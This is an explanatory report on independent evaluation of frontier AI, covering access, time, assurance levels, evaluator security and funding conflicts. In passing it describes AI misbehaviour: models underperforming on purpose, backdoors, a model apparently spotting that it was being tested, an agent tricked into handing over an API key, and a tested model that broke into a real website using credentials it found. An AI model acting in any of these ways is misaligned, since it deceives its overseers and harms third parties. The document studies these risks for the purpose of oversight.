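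Grey-box access also lets an evaluator see some of the model's internals and fine-tune the model on their own data. Language models write in small pieces of text called tokens and assign a probability to every possible next token. One benefit of grey-box access is that an evaluator who can see these probabilities can calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear. Suppose a harmful instruction is ten tokens long and Heron assigns each token in turn a probability of 0.4. The probability of the whole instruction is 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000, and an evaluator who took 300 samples would miss it 97% of the time. The calculation works only if the evaluator can write the answer down in advance. A long hacking task can succeed in too many ways for anyone to add up their probabilities.

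Fine-tuning helps with longer tasks. If a little extra training enables Heron to break into a test network, it was probably already close to having the ability, and an attacker who could fine-tune the model might get the same result. If Heron still fails after serious training, that is better evidence of a real limit.

White-box access lets evaluators see and change everything inside a model, including its weights and its activations, the internal signals it produces as it runs. Evaluators can alter the activations to see whether the model behaves in ways that no prompt had produced. They can also train detectors on the activations to look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators have used such methods to find dangerous capabilities that prompting had not revealed.

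However, the evidence for white-box methods comes from open models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model, although OpenAI's later agreement with Goodfire suggests that this may be changing. The Charnock paper is also a survey of other people's research, and it doesn't estimate how many more dangers evaluators would catch with each increase in access. Researchers could estimate this with planted cases. If two equally skilled teams examined the same models, one by prompting and the other with full access, the difference in what they caught would show how much the extra access helped.

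More access can also prevent false alarms. A model may score well on a test because the questions were in its training data, and an evaluator can check this only with information about that data. UK AISI found that evaluators will also overestimate a model if they tune their prompts on the test tasks, so it keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and testing. Evaluators with more time can rerun surprising results to check whether a success was a fluke or a marking error. Granting access is therefore in developers' own interest, because a hurried evaluator may call a harmless model dangerous.

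Information about the model matters as well as access to it. If Heron's developer filtered virology papers out of the training data, a low score on virology questions is easier to believe. If the filter let many papers through, the evaluator knows where to look harder. Transcripts of the developer's own tests can show whether a model failed because it was incapable or because the test was badly set up. They may also help explain results that look too good. Apollo Research worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had low rates of deception partly because it could tell it was being tested.

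One kind of access can only partly make up for a lack of another. Token probabilities save time because they give steadier results from fewer samples, and a good briefing saves an evaluator from rediscovering what the developer already knows. But an evaluator with a week can't read thousands of pages of internal reports. And a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, is very hard to find by prompting, even with the full training data.

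### A week or a month

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as enough time for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often had much less time in 2025, including about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run the tests they already have and find the obvious problems. They rarely have time to build new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat those that went wrong.

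UK AISI copes with short deadlines by testing in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they show something worrying, staff spend another week or two on manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming. A significant jump in capability leads to full red-teaming and perhaps trials with human participants, which can take several weeks. The first tier is the weak point because a model that shows nothing worrying there may never reach the others. UK AISI calls it an open question how often the automated tests give false reassurance.

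Evaluators can do some of the work before they get access to the model. UK AISI designs its tests, chooses its scoring methods and drafts the form of its report in advance, so it can use its few days of access for testing. This also makes it harder to adjust the method afterwards to suit the result. Preparation helps less with elicitation, because staff can't know which prompts and tools suit a model they have never used.

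If evaluators get more time before release, the developer may keep changing the model while they test it. After 20 working days, they may know a great deal about a version that nobody will use. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model and then checking the final one more briefly, but it doesn't know how to define "similar". This is a serious problem for a bounded conclusion, because the evaluator would have to assume that the last weeks of training added nothing dangerous.

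### What developers risk by opening up

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. A skilled evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and design from token probabilities, and to reconstruct parts of the model from gradients and activations. A dishonest employee of the evaluator could use a helpful-only version to assist a cyberattack. An evaluator that has learned how to get past a developer's filters has information that criminals would want, and one that works for several companies may unintentionally pass know-how between them.

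Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators work through a controlled interface. Evaluators can read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room, use accounts that expire, and see only what their part of the job requires. Charnock and colleagues therefore judge that grey-box access with substantial information, the middle of their three proposed access levels, is "clearly within reach" for frontier developers.

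That seems right for fine-tuning and token probabilities, which some developers have offered before. It is less certain for white-box work. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial in which Anthropic and UK AISI used secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip, to stop the evaluator from taking the model and the developer from seeing the tests. The trial involved only small models that were not in commercial use, and the technique needs to become far more efficient before it can handle frontier models. Until then, a developer that grants white-box access mostly has to trust the evaluator's staff and computers.

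### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and say, for each, what access an auditor needs, how long the work takes and what the auditor could still miss.

| Level | Scope and access | Duration | What it can miss | Ready, by the paper's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | One system, tested through an interface with its filters on and off; a few internal documents and interviews | Usually a few weeks, at most a few months | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already in January 2026 |
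| AAL-2, moderate assurance | One or more systems and wider company practice; grey-box access, safety cases, incident records, interviews across departments | Months | Problems outside the samples examined; long-running concealment; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | The whole company; white-box access to every model, the training data, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Sophisticated deception that defeats the monitoring; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
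| AAL-4, very high assurance | The whole company down to its chips; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Continuous | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends AAL-2, one level above the AAL-1 baseline, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible, and its dates for both assume that large investments in research begin soon after January 2026. AAL-1 costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, while the top two levels cost several million dollars a year.

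The case for the higher levels is that they guard against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company. An AAL-1 auditor might correctly find that the public version of Heron is well guarded while a large customer uses another version with fewer filters. Or the developer might connect Heron to a new tool the week after the audit. The auditor's statement would still be true of what it tested, but it would mislead a reader who took it as a verdict on the developer. At AAL-2, auditors check that the model they tested is the one in use, and at AAL-3 they monitor continuously for changes.

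Even the paper's sample conclusions for the higher levels are modest. An AAL-1 auditor reports that in three weeks it found "no evidence" that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, which is little more than a test report. The AAL-2 example is a claim review, in which the auditor confirms that it reproduced the company's own tests and that the company followed its release procedure. In the AAL-3 and AAL-4 examples, the auditor concludes that no large training run went undisclosed and that the company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning. These are strong conclusions about what the company did, but they don't cover everything its models can do.

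Much of the extra effort at the top two levels goes into catching a developer that lies. Auditors can find a secret training run by counting chips and inspecting records, but those methods can't find an ability that nobody has managed to draw out of the model. Deeper access helps with hidden abilities too, and an AAL-3 audit would include extensive study of the model's internals. Still, Brundage and colleagues accept that unknown weaknesses in the best available safety techniques could remain. No level on their scale would justify certifying that a model lacks an ability.

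The embedded teams of autumn 2026 have one feature of the higher levels. The paper suggests giving auditors at least the access of ordinary employees as a low-tech way to monitor a company continuously, and METR's staff at Anthropic have roughly this access. AAL-3 would also require authority to examine anything in the company, funding from someone other than the developer, and an oversight body able to inspect the audit itself. An embedded evaluator may therefore learn far more than an AAL-1 auditor and still fall far short of AAL-3.

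### Too few specialists

A risk opinion on Heron would need people who can build agent software, design experiments, study a model's internals, test computer security, interview managers and judge how a virologist would use the model's advice. Hardly any organisation employs people with all these skills. Brundage and colleagues expect teams from several organisations to work under a lead auditor that takes responsibility for the whole opinion. Someone then has to notice any checks that each team has left to another. For example, the biologists may assume that the security team has checked who can reach the unfiltered model, while the security team assumes that the biologists have found the model harmless.

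Few people are qualified for this work, and many of them own shares in the developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let others take part if they disclose their holdings. They also suggest training academics and graduate students, and propose an accreditation scheme with separate endorsements for fields such as biosecurity. They warn that demand for audits could exceed supply, and that "asking the impossible" of auditors encourages them to cut corners. If a law required a risk opinion on every frontier model next year, evaluators would probably produce one for each, but many would be superficial.

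Some evaluations need government involvement. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks may draw on classified information, which private firms can use only to a limited extent. But they add that much of the work on biological risk needs no clearance, because evaluators can test whether a model gives good laboratory advice on harmless procedures. Governments are slower to build new technical skills, and developers know their own models best but have an obvious interest in favourable tests. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore want different bodies to develop different tests, depending on how secret, urgent and specialised each test is.

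### Can evaluators keep secrets and run safe tests?

An evaluator with access to unreleased models is a target for thieves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (February 2026) describes its precautions. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see that model's output. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and learn that even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal information.

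The following month, someone stole credits from METR anyway. As METR (2026) recounted in August, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had largely had an AI write the software, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for the key that METR used to run public models, and over three weeks spent credits worth about $600,000. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that might have alerted it. Its staff were also used to the heavy usage and strange error messages that evaluations produce.

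In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems for weak points and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database was meant to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive material. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes the attackers never discovered it and nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public website from its internal systems and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys.

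METR reached these conclusions about its own systems with the help of a security firm it hired. Its account is detailed and fairly embarrassing, which is a reason to believe it, and METR shouldn't be judged more harshly than evaluators that publish nothing. Still, both incidents began with ordinary mistakes that good written rules had failed to prevent. A developer deciding whether to share Heron's weights would learn more from an evaluator's record of incidents and near-misses than from its security policy.

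Evaluators' tests can also cause harm. OpenAI reported that Irregular, an outside company testing its models' hacking skills, had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. The model mistook a real website for part of the exercise, broke into it through a basic security flaw, and found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular paused the evaluations and began an audit. When OpenAI described the incident, the audit had found no effect beyond that site's own data. The attack did not require an exceptionally capable model, and a more capable one could do much more damage in a poorly isolated test. An evaluator that asks for a version of a model without safeguards should first have to show that it can contain that version.

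### Who can evaluate independently at all?

Formal access is of little use to an evaluator that can't afford to use it or may lose it at any time. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) say in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that independence requires freedom to choose methods and publish findings, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to sustain the work. They distinguish authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, money and model access it depends on.

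Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that researchers who designed an evaluation but didn't control its infrastructure never had more than partial independence. The three published joint exercises of the international network of AI safety institutes followed a similar pattern. In 2025 Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the institutes that led each exercise ran the models, and there is no record that Kenya's did. The problem isn't limited to poorer countries. Adan and colleagues give the European Union's AI Office as an example of a body that ran tests designed by others.

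The study relies on public documents, and an institute with no record of running a model may still have been able to run one. Four of the twelve projects also had leaders outside Africa. But the distinction applies equally to the best-known evaluators. Adan and colleagues count computing credits from a provider as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. By that measure, METR only partly controlled the $600,000 of credits that the thief spent. An evaluator in this position can report what it found last month, but it can't promise to keep a bounded conclusion up to date unless it knows it will still have the model next month.

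### Audit now, or publish the evidence first?

Brundage and colleagues want developers and auditors to start now with imperfect methods and improve them through practice. They argue that in other industries independent scrutiny often arrived only after a disaster, which would be too late for the worst AI risks. Early habits about access and disclosure tend to shape later law. If evaluators accept a week of black-box access as normal, legislators may write that into a statute. Auditors will also need to attempt AAL-3 audits to learn how to run them.

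Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that this puts "the cart before the horse". Cotra works at METR, but the essay gives her own views. It is about the risk that people lose control of AI. An auditor needs a definite claim and an agreed way to check it, and she sees neither. Developers' statements about this risk are too vague to confirm or refute. They publish scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests. Nobody can confidently put an upper limit on the risk, even over a few months, because AI systems might suddenly begin to improve themselves much faster.

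Cotra wants evaluators to spend more of their effort producing new evidence. They would form hypotheses about what could go wrong, look for creative ways to test them, and publish as many of their findings as they can. Readers would have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust their judgement on every hard scientific question. Competing developers could learn from the published details and try each other's safety methods. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, could join the debate over standards. Everyone could see which evaluators do good work, so a developer would find it harder to hire a friendly one.

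Cotra offers METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack as an example. METR published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code, and she thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. This is a generous assessment of her own employer's report. Giving readers that level of understanding is also easier for a past incident than for a forecast about an unreleased model.

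Each side accepts part of the other's case. Cotra considers verification a valuable role for evaluators to aim for, and Brundage and colleagues admit that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI audits exist. They disagree most about how to use a small number of specialists in the next year or two. The best use probably depends on what is being evaluated. Security testers have long experience checking whether companies protect their computers, so an auditor can start there immediately. How to determine whether Heron would resist human control is still a research problem, and an official-looking opinion on it could give readers confidence that the science doesn't support.

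Evaluators can't always publish their evidence. The information that makes a strong conclusion possible is often what the developer most wants to keep secret, and some of it would be dangerous to make public. For example, an evaluator can't publish the questions and answers from a test of bioweapons knowledge to let readers check its marking. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, and give the public a summary. Cotra's approach therefore suits research on loss of control better than biology, where most readers will have to rely on someone else who has seen the evidence.

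### Who should have to prove what?

If evaluators have too little access, time and staff to show that a model is safe, perhaps they should not have to. *Shifting the burden of proof*, an early essay that uses METR's former name, ARC Evals, argues that developers should have to demonstrate safety to a government body or a government-approved one. Developers have the money, the models and most of the expertise, and the possible harm far outweighs a few years' delay. The essay compares AI with medicines. A drug company must run trials and win approval before it sells a new drug, and a small team of outsiders does not have to prove that the drug is unsafe.

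Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose Heron fails most of its bioweapons tests but does oddly well on two, and time runs out before anyone can explain why. The developer can release the model on schedule if the evaluator has to prove danger, but must wait and investigate if it has to prove safety itself. The prospect of that delay gives the developer a reason to grant evaluators access early.

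The comparison with medicines is weaker on what counts as proof. Drug regulators and companies broadly agree on how to run a trial and what result would justify approval. For AI, the essay concedes that researchers had no concrete answer to that question, and Cotra made much the same complaint in 2026. If regulators demanded proof of safety without saying what would satisfy them, they would either block every model or accept whatever the developers chose to send.

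Developers that carry the burden will also produce most of the evidence, so outsiders will depend on the company they are supposed to check. Heron's developer could run ten tests and submit the nine that went well. An AAL-1 auditor would probably not notice, because auditors at that level take most of what the company tells them on trust. Thurnherr and colleagues see a conflict of interest whenever companies develop, run or interpret tests of their own products, especially if regulators then rely on the results.

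The developer can bear the burden of proof without having sole control of the evidence. It can pay for the experiments and write the safety case, while the evaluator chooses which results to reproduce and adds some tests of its own. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 auditors to catch selective reporting partly by repeating a sample of the company's tests. They also borrow a rule from financial auditing that lets an auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion from a company's refusal to provide information without good reason. If Heron's developer won't hand over the tenth test, the evaluator can report that the safety claim is unsupported without having to show that the model is dangerous.

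## Who pays evaluators, and how does payment affect what they report?

A developer that has to show its model is safe will usually pay for much of the checking, which gives the evaluator a conflict of interest. But evaluators can't do the work without funding. Larger fees from developers would ease the shortage of funding but worsen the conflict, and banning such fees would do the opposite.

### How much can evaluators afford?

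METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). It has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how well models do industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round the same month and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. These sums are large for evaluators but very small compared with what developers raise. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that OpenAI raised $110 billion early in 2026. That is about 1,500 times METR's commitments.

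An evaluator needs only enough money to do the work behind its own statement, not enough to match a developer's spending. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit, the most basic of their four levels, costs $300,000 to $600,000. Even at the higher price, the $71 million in new commitments would pay for more than 100 such audits. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million well in 2026. At that rate, the new commitments would fund all three for more than four years. METR has taken on more work since then, but it can clearly afford test reports and claim reviews on the leading models.

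Risk opinions are harder to supply because they take so many people. METR has six employees working inside Anthropic. Placing six at each of the four developers whose internal models it studied for its Frontier Risk Report would take about half its staff, and some of the rest run the organisation. Hiring more is difficult when developers want the same people. Hashim (2026) points out in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median pay of American professors in economics, philosophy and political science. METR could afford to provide a continuing risk opinion on one or two companies, but probably not on the whole industry.

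Computing can be the largest cost of reaching a bounded conclusion. Showing with 95% confidence that Heron succeeds at an attack less than 0.005% of the time takes about 60,000 runs without a success. At an assumed $10 per run, testing one kind of attack by one version of one model would cost about $600,000. METR could afford a few such studies, but not one for every dangerous task at every release. It relies on developers to supply much of its computing for free.

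Investors' money won't necessarily fill these gaps. Businesses will pay to learn whether a model can handle their contracts or accounts, but few have a reason to pay for a test of whether it can help someone make biological weapons. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* similarly distinguishes commercial assurance, which attracts customers on its own, from safety evaluation, which depends on political support and grants. Vals AI's $40 million is therefore weak evidence that anyone can now afford to evaluate catastrophic risk.

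The largest sums come from a developer and its business partner. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. That is $200 million a year from each, nearly three times METR's total commitments. Faculty had more than 400 AI specialists when Accenture announced it would buy the firm, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). Many of them do other work, since Faculty has served over 250 customers, but no nonprofit evaluator has a comparable number of specialists.

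### Why would an unpaid evaluator hold back?

Suppose Heron's developer wants an outside opinion before release. It decides which evaluator to approach, and it can tell from published reports which ones are strict. It also sets the dates and supplies the model. If the evaluator finds something worrying, it has to decide how to word it. The developer may respond by choosing someone else for the next model, offering the same evaluator less time, or no longer providing free computing. The evaluator's staff can work this out without being threatened.

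An evaluator of frontier models has only a handful of developers to work with, whereas a financial auditor that loses one client can look for others among thousands of companies. Even an evaluator that has never charged a fee may lose access to a large part of what it studies if one developer stops working with it.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. But NPR reports that METR has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing give it an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship" with AI companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

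Even a sensible policy can create the incentive, as SecureBio's work at Anthropic shows. Reuters reports that Anthropic gave SecureBio limited access to review one chapter of a risk report, and said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. A company has good reason to try out an outside evaluator before trusting it with more. But SecureBio's reviewers write their review knowing that Anthropic will then decide whether to expand their access and publication rights.

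Weak bargaining power can also leave an evaluator with too little time to test, so it may find less even if it honestly reports everything it found. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio agreed to test Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, in five business days. It reduced the scope of the work and ended up with four days. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

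Developers can get milder reports by choosing among honest evaluators. Suppose three evaluators would put the chance that a model has a certain hidden capability at 2%, 5% and 11%, an average of 6%. If the developer hires the first because its past reports were the mildest, the public sees only the 2% estimate, even though the evaluator reported it honestly. Paying the evaluator from an independent fund wouldn't help if the developer still chose which one to hire.

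An evaluator's staff have personal interests too. A researcher may hope to work for the developer one day, with a much higher salary and access that outsiders never get. Hashim compares the movement of outside experts into AI companies with the revolving door between regulators and the industries they police. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols for the evaluators the company admitted in November. A cooling-off period delays when an evaluator's staff can move to the developer, so a job offer is less likely to influence a report in progress. It also makes evaluators' jobs less attractive in a field that already has trouble recruiting.

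Evaluators also face pressure not to be too lenient. A developer seeking public trust gains little from an evaluator that readers consider too lenient, and a nonprofit may lose donors if it seems beholden to developers. Anthropic and OpenAI still gave METR employees deeper access after METR's Frontier Risk Report published its finding about rogue deployments. However, that finding concerned AI companies in general, and by the autumn developers badly needed evaluators with a reputation for independence. A little-known evaluator that criticised one company by name might fare worse.

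Leicht suspects that developers benefit from some frightening results, because a model that can scheme or hack sounds impressively capable. The media also like such findings, so evaluators have a reason to look for them. A developer probably has more to fear from a report that its staff ignored warnings than from a report that its model is alarmingly clever, so evaluators are likely to face more pressure over the first kind.

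These pressures can more easily affect how an evaluator words a risk opinion than how it reports a test result. Another team can repeat the test to check a report that Heron answered 22% of the questions correctly. But if the evaluator calls the risk "low" when its staff privately think "moderate" would be fairer, nobody outside can show that it chose the lower rating to please the developer.

### A trial with polluting factories

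The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, run with the state's pollution regulator.

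The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The 240 in the control group hired auditors as before. For the other 233, they assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee. Technicians then visited a random sample of the factories and repeated the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the technicians' readings.

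Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, while back-checks found that 59% did. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

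The factories also reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Better reports could have this effect because a regulator read them and had the power to punish violations.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so their trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool alone. An auditor paid from a pool may still report a convenient number if nobody repeats the measurement. A plan for AI that copies the payment system but leaves out random assignment and back-checks would not necessarily bring anything like an 80% improvement.

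Evaluators could use the trial's back-checks for some of their work. A second team could rerun a sample of the tests on Heron, and testing evaluators on models with planted capabilities could measure how well they find hidden ones. Nobody can check a judgement about overall risk in the same way. The trial therefore supports reform most strongly for test reports and for claims that outsiders can reproduce.

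The Gujarat auditors reported false readings, and there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators invent results. If AI evaluators' main failing is cautious wording or a narrow choice of tests, a new payment system may do less good because there are fewer false results to prevent. Randomly assigning evaluators also can't stop a developer from answering questions slowly or supplying the model late.

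### Credit ratings and Enron

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate how likely investors were to get their money back. A bank could approach several agencies and hire the one offering the highest rating. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded (*The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report*, 2011).

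AI evaluation closely resembles the agencies' business in some ways. The agencies got repeat business from a few large clients and sold forecasts that nobody could check for years. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the evaluator who will ask least of them and judge them most generously.

But the agencies also made honest mistakes. Their models underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. If a public fund had paid the same agencies to use the same models, many of the ratings would still have been wrong. Independent payment can't make up for immature science, and the science of AI risk is less mature than that of mortgage lending.

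Banks had an especially strong motive to shop around for high credit ratings, because many investors could buy only highly rated securities. A developer gains less from finding a lenient evaluator if it can legally release a model without a favourable opinion. Laws that made release depend on an evaluator's conclusion would increase that gain and make the comparison with credit ratings closer.

The history of credit ratings also helps explain why the party being judged so often pays. Until the 1970s, investors paid for ratings through subscriptions. The agencies then switched to charging bond issuers, partly because photocopiers made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. A published report on Heron has the same problem, since anyone can read it free. Unless donors or taxpayers pay, the cost tends to fall on a company with a stake in the result.

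Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give another warning from finance. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Together, these fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could easily have survived losing Enron. But the Houston partners who handled the account had far more at stake personally.

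If the Faculty team inside Anthropic has one major client, its managers may worry about losing that client, even if Accenture, the parent company, is so large that it doesn't need Anthropic's fees. Andersen's history is a reason to consider the incentives of the people doing the work as well as those of the whole firm.

Accenture has other business with Anthropic. It is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. The two companies had earlier announced an Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help Accenture's clients adopt Anthropic's models. Unlike Andersen, which sold advice to the company it audited, Accenture sells other companies help with using Anthropic's products. It therefore stands to lose business if a critical evaluation makes those companies distrust the models.

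This doesn't show that Faculty will write a biased report, and Enron's managers committed fraud, which nobody has alleged here. But Accenture doesn't qualify as a third party under a strict definition, which requires evaluators to be separate from the developer's customers. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent on the day Anthropic announced the partnership. They wanted evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers and to accept no reward that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the first test. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict.

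### Six ways to pay

Six sources of support for evaluators are in use or under discussion. They differ in who provides the money, who chooses the evaluator, and who can end its work.

| Source of support | Who usually chooses the evaluator | Who can cut the work short |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's fee | The developer | The developer |
| Donations | Donors choose whom to fund; the developer chooses whom to admit | Either of them |
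| Free computing | The developer | The developer |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund, in Koivula and Tlaie's plan | The fund, or a developer that obstructs access |
| Government budget | A public agency | Ministers or legislators |
| Insurer | The insurer, or the developer from an approved list | The insurer, or a developer that goes without cover |

Anthropic says it will fund Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The best defence of this arrangement is that it can start at once. Developers create the risk and can easily afford the bill, and they would release more models with less outside scrutiny while evaluators waited for a public fund. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture may evaluate other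 developers and Anthropic may bring in other evaluators.

The main weakness is that Anthropic picked the firm that will judge it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on large AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. Fathom promotes a rival system of government-licensed evaluators, so it has a reason to criticise this one, but the incentive he describes is real. A developer could weaken that incentive by committing to several years of fees that it could not withdraw after a bad report. The evaluator would then worry less about its income until the contract came up for renewal.

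**Donations.** METR accepts no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by frontier developers' employees. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and UK AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. This lets METR choose its own questions and turn down work on bad terms, and it meant METR could enter Anthropic without being paid by the company.

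Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropy unpredictable and too small to sustain the whole field. METR's fundraising since then weakens this objection for METR but not for evaluators that donors have never heard of. Donors may also have strong views about AI. AFP reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's rules on donations address part of this criticism, but personal ties can remain even when no money is involved.

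Leicht also worries about donors, because many evaluators share them with groups that campaign for laws requiring evaluations. He argues that these groups are in effect lobbying for the funding and jobs of their sister organisations, which gives opponents of regulation an easy line of attack. Some evaluators may sincerely think the laws are necessary and still benefit from them. Readers can reasonably examine these evaluators' alarming conclusions more closely, just as they might examine reassuring ones from a firm that a developer pays.

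Leicht would prefer stricter for-profit evaluators that are less attached to a cause, hired by government institutes or civil society groups. This would separate the people who test models from the people who decide when testing is compulsory. Evaluators would still have a financial interest in those decisions, because a company that sells evaluations gains when a law requires them. Leicht mentions the criticism of Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft a California AI bill while involved with Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. If governments and civil society don't buy enough evaluations, the new companies will also have to seek business from developers.

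Developers give METR large amounts of free use of their models, which it needs for evaluations and research. There is a strong case for accepting it, because METR would otherwise have to buy access at developers' prices, and much of the money donated to keep it independent would go to the companies it evaluates. Free use also can't be spent on salaries, so it tempts individual staff less than a fee might.

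Free use of a developer's models affects an evaluator's budget much as a fee would, and the developer can withdraw it more easily than a donation the evaluator has already received. A public rule that gave every qualified evaluator a set amount of use for a set period could fix this at little cost, because a developer could not then reward a friendly evaluator with more. METR's disclosure of the incentive is useful in the meantime, but readers can't tell from it which sentences would have been different without the incentive.

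**Pooled industry fund.** Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They calculate that a company with $19 billion to $100 billion in such spending would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what a large American company pays its financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, set minimum qualifications for them, and move them to a different company after a fixed period.

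This breaks the link between a single developer and its evaluator, while the industry still pays. Anthropic also endorses pooled funding. In its framework, it suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on matters such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Together, the two proposals come fairly close to the system in Gujarat, though neither includes routine back-checks.

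Developers would probably find it easier to pay the levy than to give up choosing their evaluators. Four companies paying $50 million each would raise $200 million a year, which is what Anthropic alone expects to invest under its Accenture partnership. The proposal also needs a better basis for the levy than capital spending, because a developer that rents its computing power may have little such spending.

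A pool doesn't remove interests that all developers share. Each might welcome strict treatment of a rival, but none would gain from a finding that the whole industry is building models it can't control. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to convene the founding members and provide the first money. The Forum's members are developers, so the independent nonprofit would have to be free to approve evaluators the developers dislike. Rotation also has a drawback, since a new team needs months to learn how a company works and may miss what the previous team would have noticed.

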